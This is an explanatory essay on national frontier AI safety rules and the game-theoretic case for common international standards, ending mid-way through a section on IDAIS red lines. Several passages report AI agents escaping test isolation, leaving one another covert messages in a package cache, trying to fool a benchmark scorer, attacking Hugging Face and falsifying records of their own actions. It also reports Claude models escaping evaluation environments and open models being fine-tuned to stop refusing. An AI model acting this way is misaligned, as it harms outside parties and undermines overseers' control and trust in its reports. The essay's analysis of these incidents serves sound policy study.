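# Common International Standards for Advanced AI Safety and Their Equal Application Across Countries

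## Advanced AI across borders and the rules in force

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, powerful enough that its failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. Current models write software, answer research questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. A handful of companies, most in the United States and China, build these models, and people almost everywhere use them. But AI law is mostly national. As of December 2026, the European Union, the United States and China each apply different rules to much the same product, and many other countries have no rules written for frontier models.

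Supporters of common international standards want to address this mismatch with one set of safety requirements for frontier AI that applies equally to every country, including those where the developers are headquartered.

### One model, several legal systems

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company in California trains a model in a data centre in Texas. Training adjusts the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determines how it responds. The company saves the finished weights as a file and copies it to data centres in Ireland and Singapore so that the model can respond quickly. It sells access over the internet to customers in Germany and Kenya.

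Each of these places is a jurisdiction, a territory with its own power to make and enforce law. The EU is also one, alongside its member states. While the model is being trained in Texas, US federal and state law governs the site, and German and Kenyan inspectors have no power to enter it. Hosting copies in Ireland and Singapore brings in local law on matters such as electricity supply and data protection, but does not by itself bring in the EU's AI Act. The Act applies to a general-purpose model when a company places it on the EU market, wherever the company is based (*Article 2 Scope*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The Californian company therefore has duties under the Act because it supplies the German customer, and it would have them even if all its servers were in Texas.

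Kenya can apply its general privacy and fraud laws to what the service does there, and it can try to block the service, but it has no practical say over how the company trained or tested the model. The US government has more control, and on 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive that barred non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, two models made by the American company Anthropic, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. A developer's home government can use such an order to cut off users on another continent, at least while the model's weights stay on the company's own machines.

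### Norms, standards, laws and treaties

If people in the AI industry expect developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release, that expectation is a norm, whether or not the law requires it. The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, which 20 leading companies signed, by CSIS's count, put several such expectations in writing. A signatory that ignores them risks little more than embarrassment.

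A standard is a written requirement precise enough for an assessor to tell whether a company has met it. "Test for dangerous abilities" is too vague. A standard could require a company to ask its model 500 specified virology questions with the safeguards switched off, and to delay release if the model answers more than a stated share correctly. Two competent assessors should reach the same verdict on whether the company had complied.

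Through national law, a state can impose duties and punish anyone within its jurisdiction who fails to meet them. A treaty binds the states that join it under international law. It usually binds companies only once a state has written the treaty's terms into its own law, and states that don't join are not bound by it.

In practice lawmakers mix these instruments. For example, *Article 55*, the AI Act's central provision on the most advanced models, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, states in general terms the duties that parliament and ministers have made binding. Technical committees work out the detail in European "harmonised standards". Once such a standard exists, a company that follows it is legally presumed to have complied with the duties it covers.

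Rules also differ in when they apply. Rules on development govern training, testing and a company's in-house use of a model, while rules on deployment apply once the company offers the model to others. So much AI law focuses on deployment probably because a sale is easy for a government to see and happens on its own territory. But harm can occur during testing, before deployment rules apply. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents.

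### What equal application means

Equal application means holding every jurisdiction to the same standard, judging each by the same method, and imposing the same consequences for failure. Any two of these can be in place without the third.

Suppose two countries adopt, word for word, a rule that no model may give a novice effective help in making a pathogen. In the first, a state laboratory tests the model with its safeguards off. In the second, an official reads a summary written by the developer, so a pass there is much weaker evidence that the model complies. Even if both countries used the same laboratory, they could respond differently to a failed test. If the first bans the model and the second only sends the developer a letter, a company that doubts its model will pass has a reason to launch it in the second.

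The EU can fine foreign and European developers on the same terms, so its law treats them equally within the Union. But this does not oblige any other government to adopt or enforce the same requirements.

### The European Union

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, according to *Obligations on GPAI providers* by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The Commission, the EU's executive, can change the criteria as technology changes, and a provider can argue that its model should not be classified this way.

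Article 55 gives the providers of these models four further duties:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level
- report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intrusion

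The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives the details of how to meet the AI Act's fairly general requirements, and providers may rely on it to show that they comply. Signatories write a Safety and Security Framework before release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Before placing the model on the market, they also send the AI Office a Model Report on the risks they found and what they did about them. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, gives the reporting deadlines as two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices" but warned that its value depends on wide adoption. The European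 Commission has since reported that most of the relevant providers have signed. Those that don't sign must show the Commission by other adequate means that they comply.

The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. For models already on the market by then, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions. For the first year, the AI Office could only talk to companies about compliance. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, require access to a model for evaluation, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

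The European Commission can also fine companies that intentionally or negligently break the rules, give false or incomplete information, ignore an order, or refuse access for an evaluation. The Commission's *Article 101*, the consolidated legal text as of July 2026, caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap therefore applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. A company with turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, lower or raise the fine.

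The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending package, postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 where the system is part of a regulated product, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The delay does not affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. Staffing is a more practical limit on those powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites an estimate by the think tank Pour Demain that the office will need at least 160 people for model supervision by 2030, and that its projected staffing looks inadequate.

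The EU AI Act does not require official approval before a model is released. Providers report, and the AI Office may act. How far the Act applies before release is uncertain. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But under the European Commission's guidance, a company that knows it is developing a systemic-risk model must already notify the Commission, and Article 55 covers risks that stem from development. A developer that keeps a powerful model for its own use and never sells it in Europe could make a serious argument that the Act does not apply.

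### The United States

The United States had no federal statute on frontier models when CSIS closed its comparison in June 2026, and the main federal measures since then have been voluntary. The most prominent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" here means AI. An order issued the same day made it federal agencies' official term, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

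Under the accord, each company should set up four layers of control. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that the controls work, and so does an independent outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems reported. As written, the accord covers development more directly than the European rules do.

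The accord had no dates until December, when Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX accepted a timetable. The September list had xAI, another of Elon Musk's companies, instead of SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee, but the timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to complete any work.

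The accord also creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formal self-regulation with a vague reference to possible later laws, and notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it as only "a start". In this section's terms, it is a written norm. Each company sets its own minimum, so an auditor could find that all six had met their commitments even if their controls differed widely.

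Federal testing before release is voluntary as well. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarises an executive order of 2 June 2026 that led to a framework for giving the government early access to models. Three months later, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) still urged the president to publish the framework. Separately, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

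In the United States, binding rules come from the states. California's S.B. 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European threshold. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and, by the time they release a new model, a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

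New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, while California normally allows 15 days. Lawmakers in both states considered mandatory outside evaluation and dropped it, but Illinois S.B. 315, which had recently won approval when CSIS wrote, includes it. CSIS sees a common core, since the state laws and the EU Code all call for a safety framework, its publication in some form, and risk assessment and mitigation. But the state bills define catastrophe by high thresholds, such as 50 or 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage, while the EU counts wider harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The state laws may not last, because a presidential order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court, and the White House has asked Congress to override those it finds cumbersome.

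### China

China has regulated AI mainly through agency rules. The central one for chatbots and similar products is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services for the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public, so they do not cover a laboratory's internal work.

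A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. In practice, a public chatbot has to clear this process before launch. Providers must also use lawful training data and keep prohibited content, including content that threatens state power, out of their services' answers. Authorities can order corrections or suspend a service, and can impose penalties under existing data and cybersecurity laws. Separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content since 1 September 2025.

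China's technical documents are closer to standards in the strict sense than much of what Western governments have produced. TC260-003, a 2024 document on basic security requirements, required providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When human reviewers sampled at least 1,000 of them, at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. An assessor can check figures like these, but they mostly measure what a model will say and show little about whether it could help someone break into a power grid.

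China's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses the risks that dominate Western rules on frontier AI, including misuse in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the loss of human control. A national standards committee published it in September 2024 and revised it a year later. It is guidance, so companies face no penalty for departing from it.

### What each requires before release

| | European Union | US federal government | California | China |
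|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding law; voluntary Code as one way to comply | Voluntary | Binding law | Binding rules; safety framework is guidance |
| Before release | Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks; Code signatories send a Model Report | Internal controls and an outside auditor; optional government testing | Publish a safety framework, and a risk report by the day of release | Security assessment and algorithm filing for public services that could sway opinion |
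| Official clearance | None | None | None | In practice, yes, for public chatbots |
| Main risks | Weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, manipulation | Cyber, biological, chemical, unintended access to systems | Catastrophic harm above a high threshold | Mainly prohibited content |
| Model for internal use only | Uncertain | Within the accord | Periodic risk summaries to the state | Outside the 2023 measures |
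| Highest penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal from the market | None | $1 million per violation | Suspension of service; penalties under other laws |

Among these regimes, only China's requires official clearance before launch, and it uses that clearance mainly to control content. A Chinese filing therefore gives a European regulator almost no information about whether a model can help design a pathogen. None of the regimes sets a level of dangerous capability at which every developer must withhold a model. Under the European Code and the Californian law, companies set those thresholds themselves, and a report that satisfies California may rely on tests that no outsider has repeated.

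## Why one country's safety rules are not enough

Suppose one country closed these gaps by writing precise standards for frontier models, applying them to training as well as release, and hiring enough inspectors to repeat the developers' tests. Its residents would still be affected by models that companies elsewhere had built under other rules.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, lists four problems that are harder to handle without strong international coordination. An AI system built in one country can cause harm in another. Firms can relocate to avoid stricter rules. Governments differ in their capacity to oversee AI. Incompatible national standards can fragment markets or weaken safety measures. Separately, under market failures, the report describes competition, among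 both companies and countries, that penalises caution. It recommends no policy and also lists drawbacks of coordination, including limits on sovereignty.

Uneven capacity and incompatible standards make any rule less effective. Even a well-run national regime can fail if harm crosses its border, competition puts the country at a disadvantage for being cautious, or companies move outside its jurisdiction.

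### Harm that crosses borders

A cross-border externality is a harm that falls partly on countries that had no say in the decision that caused it. It can arise even when the countries are not rivals. Suppose lax rules in one country would cause 3 units of expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability) at home and another 3 in a neighbouring country. A government that counts only its own residents will relax the rules for any domestic gain above 3, but the two countries together lose if the gain is below 6. When the gain is between 3 and 6, a government that honestly weighs harms and benefits for its own voters will therefore leave the two countries worse off overall.

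An incident in July 2026 illustrates how a failure inside one company can affect another. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires an agent to break into software through a specified weakness. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit evaluator, and Greenblatt works for the safety group Redwood Research.

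The agents had permission to install software from an internal repository, which let them leave messages for one another by creating directories in the repository's cache. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Many had received impossible tasks, because the benchmark's makers had not realised that some of the weaknesses could not lead to a break-in. These agents looked for a general way to fool the automated scorer. Within hours they could generate the "flags", the pieces of data that serve as proof of a break-in, but in their written reasoning they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. Some agents also falsified the record of their own actions in small ways, in about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated.

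The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits, at its invitation. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. Earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure were out of scope. The investigators also had to use AI tools for much of the reading, and they describe these tools as often unreliable. The broad sequence of events is well documented, but the exact counts are less well documented because of these limits.

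Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers. He heads a competitor of OpenAI and wants governments to impose binding rules on the whole industry, so his forecast warrants some caution. However, the testing incidents at Anthropic and Meta support his view that the problem is not limited to OpenAI.

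OpenAI and Hugging Face both have their headquarters in the United States, but nothing in the attack seems to have depended on the victim's location. If the agents had attacked a company in Nairobi, the Kenyan government would have had no power over the test environment and probably no way to know that the test was under way. Still, a common standard might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI already intended to isolate its agents, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

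Open-weight models can cause harm across borders because the developer publishes the trained parameters, which lets anyone with the hardware run and alter the model. The developer's government can regulate everything up to publication. After that, people in other countries can keep their copies regardless of what the developer is ordered to do. An order like the US export directive of June 2026 would do little about a model whose parameters had already been published.

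Bengio and colleagues describe how users with their own copy of a model can train it further on harmful examples until it stops refusing dangerous requests, or delete the code that blocks those requests. The developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it. Hosting platforms can take copies down, but this deters casual users more than determined ones. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is a more robust defence, and can be ten times more effective at preventing this kind of tampering than defences added after training. But only the developer can do that, before release, so only a government with power over the developer can require it.

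Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish some of the strongest open-weight models, and OpenAI published two in August 2025. If the United States required strong safeguards on a dangerous ability in closed models while another country let its developers publish models with the same ability, then, given that gap, the American rule would delay access to the ability without safeguards by less than a year.

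The usual measure of the danger in openly releasing a model's weights is "marginal risk", the harm a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible, but researchers find it difficult to estimate. Open weights also let poorer communities adapt models to their own languages and let outside researchers look for flaws. The case for a common rule on open weights is strongest for abilities so dangerous that these benefits could not outweigh the risk.

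### Competition that punishes caution

A government can understand the danger, care about it, and still choose lax rules because it fears falling behind. A game between two countries, A and B, shows how. Each chooses strict or lax safety rules for its frontier developers. Leading the field is worth 10 to a country, a tie is worth 5 to each, and trailing is worth 0. If only one country is lax, it leads. Otherwise they tie. Each country with lax rules also causes expected harm of 3 to both countries. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

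| | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −3, B gets 7 |
| **A lax** | A gets 7, B gets −3 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

If B is strict, A gets 5 from strict rules and 7 from lax ones. If B is lax, A gets −3 from strict rules and −1 from lax ones. Lax rules are better for A by 2 whatever B does, because A gains 5 from its improved position in the race and suffers only 3 of the 6 units of harm. B suffers the other 3. The game is symmetric, so lax rules are also better for B, and both end up with −1 when they could have had 5.

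Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) uses computer-checked proofs to show that such a trap arises whenever each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, and everyone would do better if all cooperated than if all defected. The paper's claim about AI is conditional on the AI race having these payoffs, which the proofs do not establish.

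Now suppose the two countries agree on a penalty for lax rules. Relaxing its rules gains a country 2, so any penalty above 2 makes strict rules the better choice whatever the other country does. With a penalty of 3, a country that relaxes its rules while the other stays strict gets 4, instead of the 5 it would get by staying strict. Both countries therefore stay strict, and neither incurs the penalty.

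The result is different if the penalty of 3 applies to A alone. B faces no penalty, so it chooses lax rules. A would get −4 from lax rules (−1 minus the penalty) and −3 from strict ones, so it stays strict. The agreement has changed A's behaviour and lowered the total harm. But A would get −1 if it left the agreement and relaxed its rules, so it has good reason to leave.

The formal case for equal application is that an agreement binding only one rival gives that rival a reason to leave, however sincerely it wants safer AI. If A is the only one bound, its threat to leave also gives it some leverage over B. B prefers the one-sided deal, where its payoff is 7, to equal rules, where its payoff is 5. But if B expects A to leave the one-sided deal, it has to choose between a payoff of 5 under equal rules and −1 after A leaves.

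A penalty deters a country only if it exceeds what the country would gain from lax rules, and countries may value the lead differently. If leading were worth 14 to A and a tie 7, A would gain 4 from lax rules, and a penalty of 3 would no longer deter it. The same penalty can therefore deter one country but not another, which matters when setting penalties in a real agreement.

Amodei's proposals fit the logic of the game. He argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, but he does not commit Anthropic, which he runs, to slowing down alone. On its own, the company commits only to giving outside evaluators continuing access to its work. Limits on the pace would depend on agreement among companies in democratic countries and, as far as possible, with authoritarian governments. He presents coordination as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage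 or the United States' lead in AI".

Companies may also find it hard to reach such an agreement without government help. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that competitors who agree to pause development or share sensitive information could attract scrutiny under US antitrust law, which targets agreements to restrict output. Felstead acknowledges that the fear may be exaggerated, but it can still deter cooperation. Governments can remove that obstacle at home by law, but they face a similar problem with each other because no higher authority can penalize both.

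### When one lapse harms everyone

In the first game, two lax countries cause twice as much harm as one. That is a reasonable model of fraud or ordinary cyberattacks, but it fits less well for an engineered pandemic or AI systems that escape human control, where a single failure could cause most of the damage. A second game changes only how harms combine, so that each country suffers a single loss of 6 whether one or both are lax.

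| | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −6, B gets 4 |
| **A lax** | A gets 4, B gets −6 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

If A expects B to be strict, A prefers to be strict too, because it gets 5 rather than 4. Once both are strict, neither wants to change. But if A expects B to be lax, the loss will happen anyway, and A would rather share the lead and get −1 than trail and get −6. So the outcome where both are lax is also stable. Which outcome the countries reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

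If A assigns probability q to B being strict, A's average payoff is 11q − 6 with strict rules and 5q − 1 with lax rules. Strict rules are better for A only if q is above 5/6, or about 83%, so A should relax its rules even if it is fairly confident that B will be strict.

A penalty reduces how confident A must be that B will adopt strict rules. At a penalty of 3, a little more than one-third is enough. But to make strict rules A's better choice whatever B does, the penalty would have to exceed 5, compared with 2 in the first game. If inspections could raise each side's confidence to 90%, no penalty would be necessary. When the loss is shared, a country therefore needs convincing evidence of what its rival is doing more than it needs a fine that the rival may refuse to pay.

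Several authors think that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, has this structure. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) calls it a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, in which both states would rather cooperate but each would rather defect if the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) builds up a payoff table in steps and reaches the same structure by raising the value of mutual restraint to reflect the benefits of cooperation and deterrence. The numbers in that table, like the ones here, illustrate a judgement about the risks and are not measurements.

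Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treated it as an open question whether an AI race would produce a collective action problem. They argued that a stag hunt is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, because anything that fixes the dilemma also fixes the stag hunt. The games above show that this doesn't always hold when the stakes differ. A penalty of 3 rules out the bad result in the first game, but in the shared-loss game both countries being lax remains stable, because a country that expects its rival to be lax still does better by being lax (−4) than by being strict (−6).

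The shared-loss game resembles what economists call a weakest-link public good, where the result depends on the states that contribute least. *Why cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) distinguishes these from global public goods that depend on the single best effort and those that depend on everyone's combined effort.

Smallpox eradication is the standard example of a goal one country cannot achieve alone, because every country had to eliminate the disease. Smallpox was killing more than a million people a year when the campaign began. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, according to *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* (Resources, 2007). In *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007), Barrett finds that free riding, in which a country leaves the work to others, should not have been a problem in theory. The benefits exceeded the costs by more than 400 to 1. But some countries needed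 help to eliminate the disease, and the money for that help was hard to raise. His earlier model in *Global Disease Eradication* (2003) also suggests that without strong international institutions, countries can fail to eradicate a disease even when they would all gain from doing so.

Common AI rules look harder to achieve than smallpox eradication in one respect, because a country with lax AI rules may get ahead, whereas no country gained a strategic lead by keeping smallpox. They are easier in another way, at least for now, because an agreement on building frontier models could start with very few countries. The United States and China produced nearly nine in ten of the notable AI models of 2024, by the count that Bengio and colleagues cite. Capable open-weight models would increase the number of countries that need to take part, because people could then use a model dangerously in a country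 that has built none. Barrett's finding about capacity suggests that a government willing but unable to test models needs laboratories and trained staff more than it needs a penalty.

### What the game leaves out

The game treats each country as a single decision-maker, although governments only partly control the companies that build the models. It offers only two levels of safety and assumes that strict rules remove all harm, which no real standard does. It fixes the total value of the lead at 10, so it ignores the loss to everyone if strict rules delay a useful medicine. The game also assumes that both governments agree on the size of the danger. If B thought the harm from lax rules was close to zero, it would need a larger penalty to stay strict.

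*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) relaxes some of these assumptions. Each of n teams chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

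Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing to a rival, so the cut gains the team εse/μ. The team also loses ε/n from the added chance of disaster in cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en). If that figure exceeds 1, teams choose full safety.

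With two teams, μ at 1 and maximum enmity, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, both choose full safety. In the two-country game, lower enmity corresponds to making it less bad to fall behind. Countries could do some of this by sharing the benefits of AI, without any penalty.

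The model also gives a reason for caution about transparency. If the two hostile teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds. A team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. Because this result concerns knowledge of capability, inspectors could confirm that an AI system has met a safety standard while disclosing as little as possible about how advanced it is. They could not avoid disclosure completely, since a test of dangerous abilities reveals something about both safety and capability.

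Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let the two countries differ in strength. Each chooses to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause work on superintelligence. Four patterns result:

- If the feared cost of losing control is very high, both countries pause ("safe harmony").
- If it is low relative to the value of winning, both race ("preemption"). The first game above belongs here.
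- In between, both would rather pause together, but each fears that the other will race ("trust"). This matches the shared-loss game.
- If one country is well ahead, it may pause while the weaker one races to catch up ("subversion").

In the subversion case, penalizing the leading country achieves nothing because it already wants to pause, so the agreement has to deter the country that is behind. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that there currently appears to be limited room for a moratorium, though they see signs that it is growing. Two of them belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. A pause demands much more than a safety standard does. A less demanding restriction should be easier to sustain, but their model doesn't include one.

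Repeating the game also makes a large difference. Suppose the countries play the first game every year, and each promises to stay strict until the other relaxes, and then to be lax permanently. A country that cheats gets 7 once and −1 in every later year, instead of 5 every year. Cheating leaves it no better off if it values next year's payoff at least one quarter as much as this year's. If its rival takes two years to notice, that threshold rises to one half. Dasdan proves a general condition of this kind. Repetition can therefore deter cheating as a penalty would, provided that each side detects cheating quickly and that there is a next round. It would not deter a government that expects the first country to reach superintelligence to win permanently, because that government expects no next round.

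### Relocation to weaker jurisdictions

Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to a jurisdiction with weaker rules to avoid stricter ones. If a developer leaves strict country A for a lax country outside the agreement, A's payoff is −3, the same as against a lax rival in the first game, because A loses the lead and still suffers the harm.

The argument is simple, but there is little evidence for it in frontier AI. Bengio and colleagues define the problem but give no measured case of it. The best-known episode is a threat that OpenAI did not carry out. In May 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply, according to a Reuters report cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025).

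Companies have responded to EU rules by withholding or delaying products there. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main worry was privacy law on training data. The same year, Apple delayed its AI features in Europe because of EU competition rules, then launched them there in 2025. Europeans got some products late or not at all, while both companies carried on as before elsewhere. Neither moved its research or changed how it tested models for dangerous abilities.

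Regulation has probably caused little relocation so far. The AI Act also covers foreign suppliers, so a developer that moved its laboratory out of Europe but kept its European customers would still have to comply. Frontier development needs enormous data centres and scarce specialists, which are concentrated in a few places. Existing rules have also put few strict demands on training itself, so developers have had little reason to leave.

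For the same reason, the lack of known cases doesn't show that companies would stay under stricter rules. A law that required government inspectors inside every large training run would give developers a much stronger motive to leave than a duty to publish a safety framework. Some moves might also be hard to detect, because a company that builds its next data centre abroad doesn't announce a departure and may have chosen the site for cheap electricity. It is reasonable to guard against relocation when drafting rules on development, but relocation is a much weaker argument for common standards today than cross-border harm or competition between governments.

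### The objection that rules hand the lead to China

Many American politicians and companies draw the opposite lesson from international competition. Abiri cites Vice President Vance, who warned at the 2025 Paris AI summit that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", and OpenAI, which wrote to the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that the United States would "hand an enormous advantage to China" if it alone stopped work on superintelligence. The institute pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

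Abiri, a law professor, calls this way of thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues against it on national security grounds. He disputes the three assumptions it depends on: that a lead gained by giving up safety rules would last, that the rules really slow developers down, and that the country would be safer ahead without safeguards than it would be with them.

The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, according to a 2025 index that predates the much faster progress of 2026. Amodei writes that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI has drastically sped up development since about the summer. If that continues, a lead of a few months could widen. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts expect the first country to reach superintelligence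 to gain a decisive advantage, while others think spies would soon erase it. The shrinking gap is evidence against a lasting lead, but nobody can now rule one out.

The reply is weakest on speed. Abiri cites companies' reports that good governance streamlines their work, but much of the research he relies on concerns environmental rules, which generally had small effects on competitiveness and sometimes encouraged innovation. He even credits environmental standards with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD. None of this shows how much a frontier developer would lose by holding back a finished model for several months of testing while a rival releases its own, and the loss could be large.

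He is most convincing on security. A country that drops its safeguards endangers itself as well as others, because its models could help a terrorist make a pathogen or a hostile state spread disinformation, and its laboratories could lose control of an advanced system. In the first game, this is the harm of 3 to the lax country, which defenders of the objection tend to leave out.

Even so, a country acting alone would do badly to follow Abiri's advice that the only way to win is not to play, because in both games a strict country facing a lax rival gets the worst possible result. The objection therefore holds only against strict rules that bind one side. Both countries do far better when both are strict than when both are lax, so an American who worries about China's lead has reason to want the same rules to bind China, if the United States can check that they do.

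The objection also assumes that China is racing. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Alibaba's plan is stronger evidence of the company's ambition than of the government's. If Rendall and colleagues are right, the United States could provoke the race it fears by discarding its own safeguards. In the shared-loss game, doing so would make China less confident that the United States will be strict, which would give China less reason to be strict itself.

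How much a rule slows a country's own developers therefore matters more than whether it counts as regulation. In the first game, a country with lax rules gains 5 in the race and loses 3 at home. If a requirement set the country back only 2 in the race and still saved it 3 at home, the country should adopt it alone, whatever its rival did. Incident reporting and published safety frameworks are probably requirements of this kind. A duty to withhold a dangerous model until it passes outside tests may not be, and a government that imposes one has good reason to insist that its rivals do the same.

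## Turning a shared norm into a testable standard

A government that wants its rivals to accept the same duty has to specify what that duty requires. American, Chinese and European officials could all plausibly endorse a norm against releasing AI systems that give serious help in making biological weapons. The norm is easy to agree to because it leaves open how much help is serious, how an assessor would detect it, what a developer must do about it and whom the developer must tell. Two governments can answer those questions differently and both comply with the norm.

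### What rivals have already agreed

Scientists have gone further than governments in agreeing on the wording. At a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in March 2024, senior researchers from China and the West drew up five "red lines". The researchers agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself, or consistently mislead its makers and regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines.

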